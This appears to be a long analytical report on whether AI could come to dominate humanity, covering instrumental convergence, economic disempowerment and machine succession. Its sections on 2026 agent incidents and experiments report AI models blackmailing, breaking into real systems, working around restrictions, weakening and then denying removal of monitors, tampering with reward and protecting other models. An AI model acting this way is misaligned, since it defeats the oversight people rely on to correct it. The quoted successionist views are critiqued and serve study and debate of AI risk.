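The chess programs Boudry cites behave as instrumental convergence predicts within the game, although they seem to count against the theory because they are still easy to switch off. AlphaZero's training rewarded it only for the results of games, yet it learned to protect its queen and restrict its opponent's moves, because both help to win. It never protects its power supply, because chess moves are the only actions it can represent or take. Agents with internet access do not have this limit.

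Russell's reasoning also has a weakness. It assumes a machine that consistently pursues a fixed objective, and it isn't clear that today's language models do this. They first learn to imitate human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful and to respect limits. This can make a model safer than Russell's coffee machine, but imitation can also supply motives that Zador and LeCun left out, so a model might act to preserve itself without having evolved a survival instinct. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation for why Claude resorted to blackmail in tests. The company blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says that newer models no longer behave this way.

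### What AI agents did in 2026

By 2026 there was evidence from real agents. In July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company blamed the test setup in part, but also motivated reasoning in the models (they may have explained away signs that the systems were real) and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

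In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehavior. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One later denied removing a monitor. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence but doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

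The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell quotes, doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that a machine can understand that something is a problem for humans without treating it as a problem itself. For example, the OpenAI agents recognized that the safeguards were at stake and weakened them anyway.

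But none of this amounts to an attempt to gain power. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent that broke into Hugging Face could fairly be called "rogue" if the word meant behavior far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had malicious goals of its own. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of another set of cases as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some oversteps did not help with a task. One Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, apparently because it was making up sample text for a web form.

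An agent that wanted power for its own sake would presumably go on collecting passwords or computers after finishing its task. These accounts describe agents that took what they needed for the task. The accounts support the idea that a goal can give an agent reason to get around limits set by humans, but not Ngo's premise that agents will have lasting, large-scale goals.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that flawed training can strengthen such behavior. Researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which it could get a high score by cheating, then placed it in simulated scenarios. It broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Zador and LeCun's argument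 gives no reason to expect this result, since the model had not evolved and nobody had asked it to attack anyone. But the researchers chose flawed tasks on purpose, so the result does not show that every capable model will behave this way.

In some simulated tests, models have shown motives beyond the assigned task. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that disobeyed a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation. If such motives proved stable outside simulations, they would be better evidence for Ngo's second and third premises than any of the break-ins.

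Agents have also become harder to supervise. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a list kept by METR, which tests AI models, included 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to hide something. At that point none of the listed agents had taken effective steps to disable a monitor, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. In one of OpenAI's October cases, which came later, the agent removed the monitor.

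An agent can do serious damage without hostile aims. Smith says his pet rabbit bit him by accident while trying to move a towel, and that he would be dead if the rabbit had been a tiger. Scientific American makes a similar point about agents, which can cause harm with only a broad goal and access to the real world. But causing harm, even a death, does not by itself make an agent dominant.

### Would rivals with different aims coexist?

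Even machines with lasting goals of their own might leave people alone. In nature, species with different interests usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch there. People keep bees for honey and pollination, and hikers stay away from bears. Some writers conclude that misaligned AI would probably coexist with humans too. They point out that greater ability would make it easier for AI to destroy people, but also to trade with them or avoid them.

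One problem with this argument is its choice of examples. Most species coexist because they need different things, as whales and oak trees do. Machines and people both need electricity, land and metals, so the relevant examples are species that compete for the same resources. Farmers who wanted land occupied by large wild animals have usually taken it. Indifference would also offer people little protection, since people who drain a marsh destroy the frogs' habitat, usually without any hostility toward the frogs.

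The argument is weakest when one side is much more powerful. Suppose two rivals want a resource worth 100, and sharing it equally gives each of them 50. If they are evenly matched, each wins a fight half the time and loses 30 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 to each, so both do better to share. If one side instead wins 99 percent of the time and loses only 2 by fighting, a fight is worth 0.99 × 100 − 2 = 97 to that side. It then does better to share only if peace also brings it something worth more than 47, such as the other side's labor.

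Such benefits can disappear. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and trucks did their work more cheaply, so farmers stopped breeding them. If machines came to do for themselves everything that people do for them, people would lose their value as partners in the same way.

A powerful group may spare a much weaker one because it cares what happens to it. Gorillas still have some forest partly because people care about them. If machines became so powerful that they had nothing to fear or gain from people, human survival would likewise depend on whether developers had made the machines care about people.

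## Can machines dominate an economy that humans own?

Machines could do nearly all the work in an economy without dominating it, because doing the work does not by itself bring income, property or power. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue in the 1780s, enslaved people made up about nine tenths of the population and did almost all the work on the sugar plantations, while the planters took the profits and gave the orders. Although the planters depended on their labor, the enslaved people gained power by rebelling, not by doing a larger share of the work. Their uprising in 1791 began the revolution that ended slavery in the colony.

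"Economic dominance" can refer to any of four shares:

- **Production:** how much of the economy's output machines produce.
- **Income:** how much of its wages, profits and rents machines receive.
- **Ownership:** how much of its land, companies and other assets machines own.
- **Spending:** how much of its spending machines direct, and so how far they decide what gets made.

Suppose a retired couple owns a bakery where robots do all the work. The robots' share of production is 100 percent, but the couple receives the profits and can sell the robots, and customers determine through their spending whether the bakery makes rye or white bread. If the couple lets software choose which ovens to buy, machines also direct some of the spending but still own nothing.

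At present, people supply most of the work and most of the demand. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. The two shares overlap because workers spend their wages. If machines took over the work, people would lose those wages unless they could still find something to sell.

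### Would anyone still hire people?

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs usually appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do to perform it, even if the others are better at everything. Smith defends this view in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2026 repost of a 2024 essay. In his example, an AI system can use some amount of computing to do medical work worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth only $200. But the same computing would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so its owner does better to use it there and leave the medical work to the doctor.

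The theory shows that both sides gain from the exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough for people to live on, as Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, points out in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*. In Smith's example, the AI is five times as productive as the doctor, so replacing an hour of the doctor's work takes a fifth of an hour of the AI's computing. That fifth could have earned $400 in engineering, so a doctor who charges $200 is safe. But if new data centers open until a full hour of computing earns only $100 in its next best use, replacing the doctor's hour costs $20, and few patients will pay a human much more than that.

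Smith thinks computing will stay valuable however much of it there is, because a richer society will find more uses for it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) partly supports him with a mathematical model in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing. In the model, machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and food, though people may keep some of the rest, such as crafts and hospitality. Wages settle at or below the value of the computing needed to replace each worker. Because computing still has other uses, this value does not fall to zero, and average wages end up higher than before.

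Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, because land and energy may also run short. He starts from a standard equation for output,

Y = A L^a K^b,

where L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is aAL^(a−1)K^b. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with land accounting for the remaining 0.1. If AI workers multiply the labor supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would make up the difference.

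Barnett expects technology to support wages for years, but not forever, because physical limits will eventually slow innovation while the supply of land stays fixed. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. His disagreement with Smith is therefore mainly about what will be scarce. Human work keeps some value if chips and chip factories limit the number of AI workers, but if the limit is energy or land, people and machines compete for it.

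### The wages of horses

Horses lost that kind of competition. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, because steam engines could not plow most fields or deliver goods from door to door. By 1924, gasoline engines had helped cut the number to under two million. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Greenspun quotes, says there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage "did not pay for their feed".

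Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Smith explains that this did not save them because they required city land for stables and a lot of human labor, both of which people could use more profitably in other ways. He fears that the owners of AI could similarly bid up the price of energy until others cannot afford food, so he would limit the land and energy that data centers may use.

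*What about the horses* is more hopeful because horses could not learn to drive tractors, whereas farmers could, and farmers still earn a living although food has become much cheaper. AI is also much better than people at some tasks but only slightly better at others, so people can specialize in the latter. One commenter replies that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a new human worker, but about 20 minutes to start a new AI worker. The reply is strong because Smith's example depends on a shortage of AI workers. Wherever machines are even slightly cheaper than people, their owners can keep adding more.

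A better reason for hope is that people, unlike horses, can own shares and vote. A horse had to earn its feed or depend on its owner's affection, but a person whose labor is worthless could still live comfortably on dividends or a state pension. Whether people would have such an income depends on who owns the machines.

### An economy that belongs to a few people

Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would direct nearly all income to the owners of capital. Until now, production has required both capital and labor. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable. Robots that can swing the hammers would end this balance, and capital's share of income, historically between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries, would approach 100 percent.

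That income would be very unequal, because wealth is distributed very unequally. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell puts it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

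Restrepo also finds that labor's share of income approaches zero in his model, although wages do not. That share can be no larger than the share of all computing that takes place in human brains. On the highest estimate he cites, a brain performs about 10^18 operations per second, so 8 billion people perform 8 × 10^27. If computers performed 10^30, labor could receive at most 0.8 percent of income. People would still earn at least as much as before, because their share would have shrunk through enormous economic growth that didn't depend on their labor.

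In both accounts, machines do almost everything but have no income and own nothing. The dominant group would be the humans who own the machines, and they might have more power over everyone else than any aristocracy has had.

### Machines that need resources

The analysis changes if machines use resources for themselves. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018) drops this distinction in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. He imagines a visitor from another galaxy who sees people constantly checking little black boxes and cannot tell whether the people or the boxes are in charge. In his framework, humans and machines both supply work and absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. According to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, he thinks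 food and electricity have the same basic economic function.

Korinek then asks how many humans and machines an economy can support at once. If machines are unproductive, each one uses up resources that could have supported people. If they produce more than they use, they can support additional people, as tractors did. But when land or energy runs short, people and machines compete again, and the outcome depends on who commands more resources. Machines could gain resources within the property system, by earning and saving more than people do, or outside it, as a computer virus does when it takes over someone else's processing time. Korinek concludes that machines could have an economy in which they trade only with each other, and its mines and factories could keep running even if humans bought nothing.

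His framework shows that an economy can be consistent without human customers. But treating food and electricity as equivalent leaves out whose purposes the spending serves.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish two stages. In the first, machines do the work and humans consume what they make. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for goals that don't benefit people. They model an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all the capital, and ask how heavily a government should tax it. This could happen if a few AI systems controlled most capital and their human owners already had all they wanted, or if AI systems accumulated resources because resources are useful for almost any goal.

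Suppose the entity has 100 units of capital, which grow to 125 over a year. In the model, if the entity values next year's spending at 96 percent of this year's, it spends 5 units on its own goals. The government takes 4 percent of the remaining 120, which gives people 4.8 units to live on and leaves 115.2 as the next year's capital. People's consumption then grows by about 15 percent a year, doubling roughly every five years. The 4 percent rate is best for people who are as patient as the entity. A higher rate would give them more now but slow the growth of what they can tax later.

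The people in this example own no capital and do no work, yet they get richer every year. They set the tax rate, and the machine pays the tax. As long as that is true, the machine is more a source of income for them than a ruler over them, even though it owns everything. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can collect the tax and will spend it on people. The case for gradual disempowerment is that both assumptions could fail.

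### When states and firms no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. A coffee chain sells people coffee because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has done much to persuade states to build schools and extend the vote, including in South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations.

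AI could remove this dependence without any machine seizing power. Competition would push companies to stop requiring human approval, as Hendrycks also argues. Young people would stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers even more reliant on AI. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of some oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they collect little tax from them.

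People could lose economic power in two ways. In relative disempowerment, they stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy, while more of it goes into computing projects that mean nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

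One objection is that governments already look after many people whose work they do not need. Democracies spend heavily on retirees, who vote in large numbers. Norway has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still depends on workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a large income from natural resources, but we cannot tell from it whether they would survive for generations if citizens had only their votes to offer.

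Kulveit and colleagues discuss another objection, that states, markets and culture would keep each other in check. A government could tax AI profits, for instance, and pay everyone an income. They reply that this would move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on it for their living while it no longer depended on them. Companies can also weaken these checks, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public opinion.

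Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides toward disaster almost without opposition. He counters that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. They may even act before the technology arrives, as when customers who expect a bank to fail ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

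Jedlička's criticism is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment would be slow and quiet, but it doesn't show that people would win. Workers in the nineteenth century gained shorter hours and the vote partly because their employers needed them and they could strike. The more work machines do, the weaker the threat of a strike becomes, so resistance would have to succeed early. Expectations could also speed up disempowerment, because a government that expects its rival to automate its army has a reason to automate its own first. The criticism therefore makes the outcome harder to predict.

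### From 1 percent to half in 19 years

A machine-run sector could grow from a very small part of the economy to a very large one within a generation. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of output and grows by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Its size relative to the rest is 1/99 at first and grows by a factor of 1.30/1.02, or about 1.275, each year. The two are equal when

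(1/99) × 1.275^t = 1,

which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.275, or about 19 years. The sector reaches 10 percent after 10 years and 90 percent after 28. The human part of the economy never shrinks, and by year 19 it is 46 percent larger than at the start.

The result depends on measuring growth in money rather than quantity. If the sector's output grew by 30 percent a year but its prices fell by 20 percent, its sales would grow by only 4 percent, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. The sector would then take about 237 years to reach half of the economy. Farming similarly produces far more food than it did in 1800 but makes up a much smaller part of rich economies. Trammell expects AI to avoid this pattern only once human labor no longer limits production. Thirty percent growth for 19 years would also multiply the sector's output by about 146, and the sector would need enough power stations and chips to support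 that output.

Even in year 19, the 50 percent figure measures only production. The other shares depend on how people arrange ownership. The table assumes the sector pays no wages or taxes.

| Arrangement in year 19 | Output machines produce | Income machines receive | Assets machines own | Spending machines direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People own the sector and choose how to spend its profits | 50% | 0 | None | 0 |
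| People own it, but AI agents reinvest 80% of its income as they see fit | 50% | 0 | None | 40% |
| The sector owns itself | 50% | 50% | All of the sector's | 50% |

### What would make this machine dominance?

Legal ownership alone would not let machines dominate an economy. A baby can inherit a fortune and control none of it, and Korinek and Lockwood's entity owned everything but paid whatever tax people set. Ownership would still help machines, because courts and police would protect their property from people who tried to take it back.

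Spending money for its own ends would bring a machine closer to dominance, but only if it could keep doing so. A bookkeeper who embezzles also spends a company's money for his own ends, but he loses that power when the company finds out. Owners' inability to direct what they own would not by itself make machines dominant either. Millions of people who invest through pension funds have almost no say in how companies operate, but that power is held mostly by human managers.

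Machines would dominate an economy if they directed much of its spending toward ends that people did not share and the owners could no longer redirect it. If replacing the agents that reinvest 80 percent of the sector's income would stop food deliveries, those agents could keep building data centers that the shareholders never wanted, even though humans still owned every share. This is the reversibility test applied to money, and ownership laws would not change the result.

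No major legal system currently treats an AI system as a person who can own property or sign contracts for itself. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court upheld the refusal of patents for two inventions attributed to an AI system called DABUS, because only a person can be an inventor. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but this never became law.

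Companies offer a way around these rules because a company is a legal person and an AI agent can make its decisions, though the company normally has human owners who can dismiss the agent. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that in some American states a person could set up a company that follows a program's instructions and then leave it with no human members, but other scholars dispute this. A program could also hold the only password to a cryptocurrency account, so that nobody else could spend the money, including its legal owner.

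The economy is still a long way from any of this. US Census Bureau surveys show a rising share of businesses using AI, but only a minority of employees use it at work every day. So far, people are adopting AI as a tool, and the economy still needs workers.

Figures on use also don't measure who directs the spending. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labor and capital, along with how much AI systems spend without supervision. Unsupervised spending would probably be the earlier warning sign, because it could become very large while people still owned everything.

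## When would a machine takeover count as succession by a new species?

A machine takeover would count as succession by a new species if the machines formed a species, derived from humans, took over the position humans now hold, and kept it. Many scenarios meet only some of these conditions, and writers often shift between scenarios without distinguishing them. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes human-level AI first as an invasive species like the cane toad or the kudzu vine, then as a second intelligent species sharing the Earth with people, and finally as a "successor species" that replaces them. But an invasive species is not necessarily a successor, since the cane toads that overran northern Australia are not the successors of any Australian animal.

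### Five processes under one name

The phrase "successor species" can refer to any of five processes:

- Descent with change: one species gradually turns into another, as steppe mammoths gave rise to woolly mammoths.
- Competitive replacement: one species is better than another at getting the same resources. Gray squirrels have displaced red squirrels from most of England and Wales.
- Ecological succession: earlier species prepare the ground for later ones. At Glacier Bay in Alaska, alders enrich the soil that retreating ice has left bare, and spruces then grow on it and shade the alders out.
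- Invasion: a species arrives from elsewhere and spreads quickly, whether or not it takes another's place.
- Merger: two species become parts of one organism, as two kinds of microbe did in the ancestry of every plant and animal.

These processes can overlap. Gray squirrels, brought over from North America in the 1870s, were invaders before they were competitors. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) compares their spread with one human society displacing another. He calls such displacement largely ecological, because societies do not leave offspring societies the way beehives leave new hives.

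AI Frontiers focuses mostly on invasion. Users stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for about $200 in server fees, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so there is good reason to guard the weights of dangerous models. But machines also resemble the spruces at Glacier Bay, which grow in soil that alders have enriched. People have prepared the ground for machines by building power grids and chip factories and by writing down what they know. Guarding the weights would not prevent a takeover of this kind, because nothing would need to escape. Unlike alders, people could stop this work when they see early signs of being replaced.

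### Which outcomes would be succession?

A successor, in the sense used here, derives from its predecessor and replaces it in the same role. The spruces do not qualify, since they don't descend from alders.

Whether machines derive from humans depends on what has to be passed on. Machines inherit no genes, but a language model learns from people's writing, much as the student model in the earlier example learned from the base model's answers. If this kind of learning counts as descent, a chatbot derives from humanity, but a system trained only on river levels and shipping times does not.

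The table assumes machines of the chatbot kind. The role in question is dominance by control, including control over land and other large animals.

| Outcome | Do machines take over the role? | Do humans lose it? | Is it succession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out, and machines run the land and industry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans survive without control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines keep humans and care for them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
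| Humans die out, and the machines soon break down | Briefly or never | Yes | No |
| Humans and machines gradually merge | Not as a separate group | Only those who stay separate | Descent with change, with no separate machine successor |

Succession requires something to take over the role humans held, so human extinction alone is not enough. If a pandemic killed everyone and a few automated data centers kept running in the desert while forests grew back over the farmland, nothing would have taken over that role. Even machines that briefly controlled the land would be poor successors if their hardware wore out with nobody to replace it. They would resemble the ferns that spread across much of North America after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago and then gave way to other plants.

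Succession does not require human extinction either. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies and expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. The biophysicist Stock (2026), in *"We're the best servants anyone could dream of!"*, also expects AI to keep humans, because they are so useful to it. That would protect people only while they stayed useful, and horses, for example, stopped being useful. How machines treat people matters enormously to those people, but it does not affect whether the machines have succeeded them.

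Even a clear case of succession would be succession by a single species only if one family of models ran nearly everything.

### How two organisms become one

Merger is the hardest of the five processes to classify because it changes what counts as an individual. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition in individuality. Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole and come to share its reproductive fate. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells joined into many-celled bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

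A transition is fraternal if the parts are relatives, like the cells of a body, and egalitarian if they are unrelated. The standard egalitarian example is the complex cell found in all plants, animals and fungi. It began when a bacterium and another kind of microbe, an archaeon, formed an association, and over time the two came to reproduce as a unit.

Natural selection can act on partnerships as wholes only if they vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them. But a loose partnership cannot reproduce as a unit, and selection among partnerships cannot produce that ability until some already reproduce. Rainey argues that, through what he calls scaffolding, the surroundings can at first provide a way for partnerships to reproduce as units.

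His 2023 paper describes an experiment showing how it works. Researchers put two strains of bacteria, one glowing green and the other red, into 60 small wells. Every two days they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the other 30. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an even mixture, the red strain survived. The two strains could not reproduce as a pair on their own, but the researchers' rule reproduced them as a pair, and selection among wells outweighed selection among cells.

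### A child's inherited AI

Rainey thinks a law could do for humans and AI what the researchers did for the bacteria. The law would require every person to carry an AI device, and every child to receive a new device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it. Pairs of humans and devices would then differ from one another, have offspring and resemble their parents. If some devices helped their owners raise more children, their contents would spread along with the families. Something like this already happens when parents hand down a phone with their apps and subscriptions on it. The devices depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection to make people depend on the devices too.

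He considers the objection that people have always passed down tools such as hammers, which also affect who survives. He replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas AI learns from people and influences what they do next, so people and AI could adapt to each other much faster.

That is a real difference, but human generations are slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations, at 28 years each, would take nearly a thousand years. AI companies replace their models every few months. A child's device might carry the parents' notes and settings, but it would run the company's latest model, the same one the neighbors' children had, so the pairs would hardly differ in the model, the part that mattered most.

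Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that AI as a whole, rather than a device for each person, could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in a Santa Fe Institute news brief, 2025). People would supply energy and reproduction, while AI would handle information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see: AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI systems shape each other, and many people rely on AI to remember and decide things.

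These signs show dependence, but a transition requires more than that. People also depend on electricity, and nobody thinks they are becoming one organism with the power grid. In a blog post, Bownds (2025) takes the proposal to mean that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between hybrids of culture and AI. But such hybrids could displace each other, as squirrels do, even if the hybrids never had offspring.

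### Three routes to a composite

Rainey's 2026 paper deals with this gap by asking how a lineage's own products could become part of its reproduction. He calls such a change "autogenic", and he describes three routes by which humans and AI might be joined:

- Lasting infrastructure: AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, as today's language models largely do. They change which people do well, but the combination of human and AI has no offspring.
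- Partnership: AI systems that reproduce on their own form alliances with people. The partners' interests could conflict, so each would need ways to punish or avoid partners that cheated.
- Inheritance: AI passes from parents to children by a fixed rule, as in the example of the devices. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

A lineage can also produce something that harms it. A tumor that began in one dog thousands of years ago still spreads from dog to dog as living cells, and similar cancers infect Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. These cancers descend from animals but now evolve separately and harm the animals they infect. Feral AI would resemble them more than it would an invader like the cane toad, because it too would have come from the species it harmed.

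Businesses might offer a faster route to a composite than families. They vary and compete, but they do not normally reproduce. Rainey suggests this could change if a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system. The owners could then copy the system into a new office, where it would recruit staff and recreate much of the parent firm. Competition would favor firms that copied themselves reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who followed the system's instructions. Schönfeldt takes up the same possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, because it is still unclear how people and AI lineages that reproduce separately could come to evolve as one.

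A firm of this kind could found a branch in weeks, so slow human reproduction would not hold it back. But its employees would have their children outside the firm, and those children could work elsewhere. People would be more like gut bacteria, which each body mostly picks up from its surroundings, than like parts that the firm itself reproduces.

### Who is dominant after a merger?

If humans and AI did become one evolutionary individual, there would be no separate machine species to dominate humans. Human cells came from the merger of an archaeon and a bacterium, which are no longer separate species within the cell. One part of a merged organism could still control another, however. The archaeon's descendant became the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that having started the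 partnership would not protect people, who could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

Hochberg is less worried about such a transformation. The Max Planck Institute quotes him as calling it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many past transitions the parts lost their autonomy and more stable forms of life resulted. But people, unlike mitochondria, can care about losing their autonomy. The new individual might not have a mind of its own to make up for that loss. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a composite that is a single unit of evolution would need further organization to be a single thinker as well.

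Some people would probably refuse to merge. If the merged beings then took their land and jobs, those who refused would have lost their position to a successor, but one that was partly human and descended from their relatives.

Szathmáry uses the same vocabulary for a very different outcome. In a statement from HUN-REN, he warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement would not be a transition in individuality, since the humans who were replaced would not be part of a new whole. It could still be a major transition, because Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith, who developed the theory in 1995, also counted changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of language.

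The difference affects what precautions would work. Szathmáry and his colleagues want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction. That would rule out rival lineages, but it would not prevent a merger through inherited devices, because people do all the copying in a merger of that kind.

### Machines as heirs

Some writers welcome succession because they regard the machines as humanity's children. The best-known version of this idea is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his hope that "the children of our minds" will flourish once human genes have lost their long arms race. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, says that succession to AI is inevitable and people should not resist it.

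In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

Sutton's comparison with children does not fully support his conclusion. Parents can't switch their children off, but societies have police and courts to deal with grown children who attack people. Parents also expect their children to outlive them, not to kill them. A company that built humanity's successor would replace everyone else's children too, which a couple does not do by having a child. Even if succession is inevitable, people can still have reason to delay it, just as they go to the doctor although everyone eventually dies.

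Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard. He defines a "worthy successor" as one so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide "the future path of life itself". About 100 guests discussed the idea at a gathering in San Francisco in 2025, according to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published on 28 May 2026, reports on an invitation-only symposium on the same theme. One speaker there, the former congressman Brad Carson, dissented, saying AI could be "just a tool for us".

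Faggella's definition at least rules out a successor that merely defeats humans. But it relies on what people would prefer, and a very capable AI might be good at shaping preferences. If it had persuaded people that it was wise, their being glad to hand over control would be poor evidence that it was. They would also be unable to reverse the decision afterward.

Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that attention to people like Sutton hides a more common view. Many technologists reject replacement by separate machines but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argues that this would also replace the human species. In this report's terms, it would be descent with change or merger. Whether it harmed anyone would depend largely on what happened to people who declined.

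The forum post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for such views. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, but less so if replacement seems heroic or inevitable. This may be why the idea spreads, but a comforting belief can still be true, so its merits have to be judged separately.

On a milder version of this view, machines would be valuable for what they might preserve. Thu Vân reports in *AI may one day carry torch of human culture, says Richard Dawkins* that the biologist told an audience in Seoul in September 2026 that AI might carry human culture forward after humans had gone extinct. If a disaster were going to kill everyone anyway, it would be better for Shakespeare and geometry to survive in machines than to vanish, but that is no reason to cause the disaster.

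### Could "us" include machines?

If machines counted as some of us, we might not be extinct in a world that contained only machines. *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Sauchelli, shows that common definitions leave this possibility open. Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk partly as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Toby Ord says that "humanity" should cover any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Hilary Greaves would not be concerned merely because humans had evolved into another species.

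Sauchelli compares two theories of what people are. According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism. If so, no machine could be one of us, however clever or kind. An animalist can extend the theory to later biological species that descend from humans, but not to silicon-based machines.

According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, held together by such things as memories, plans and character. Some superintelligent machines might then belong to our kind if consciousness depends only on how a system is organized, a view called functionalism. But if consciousness needs a biological brain, ordinary computers are excluded.

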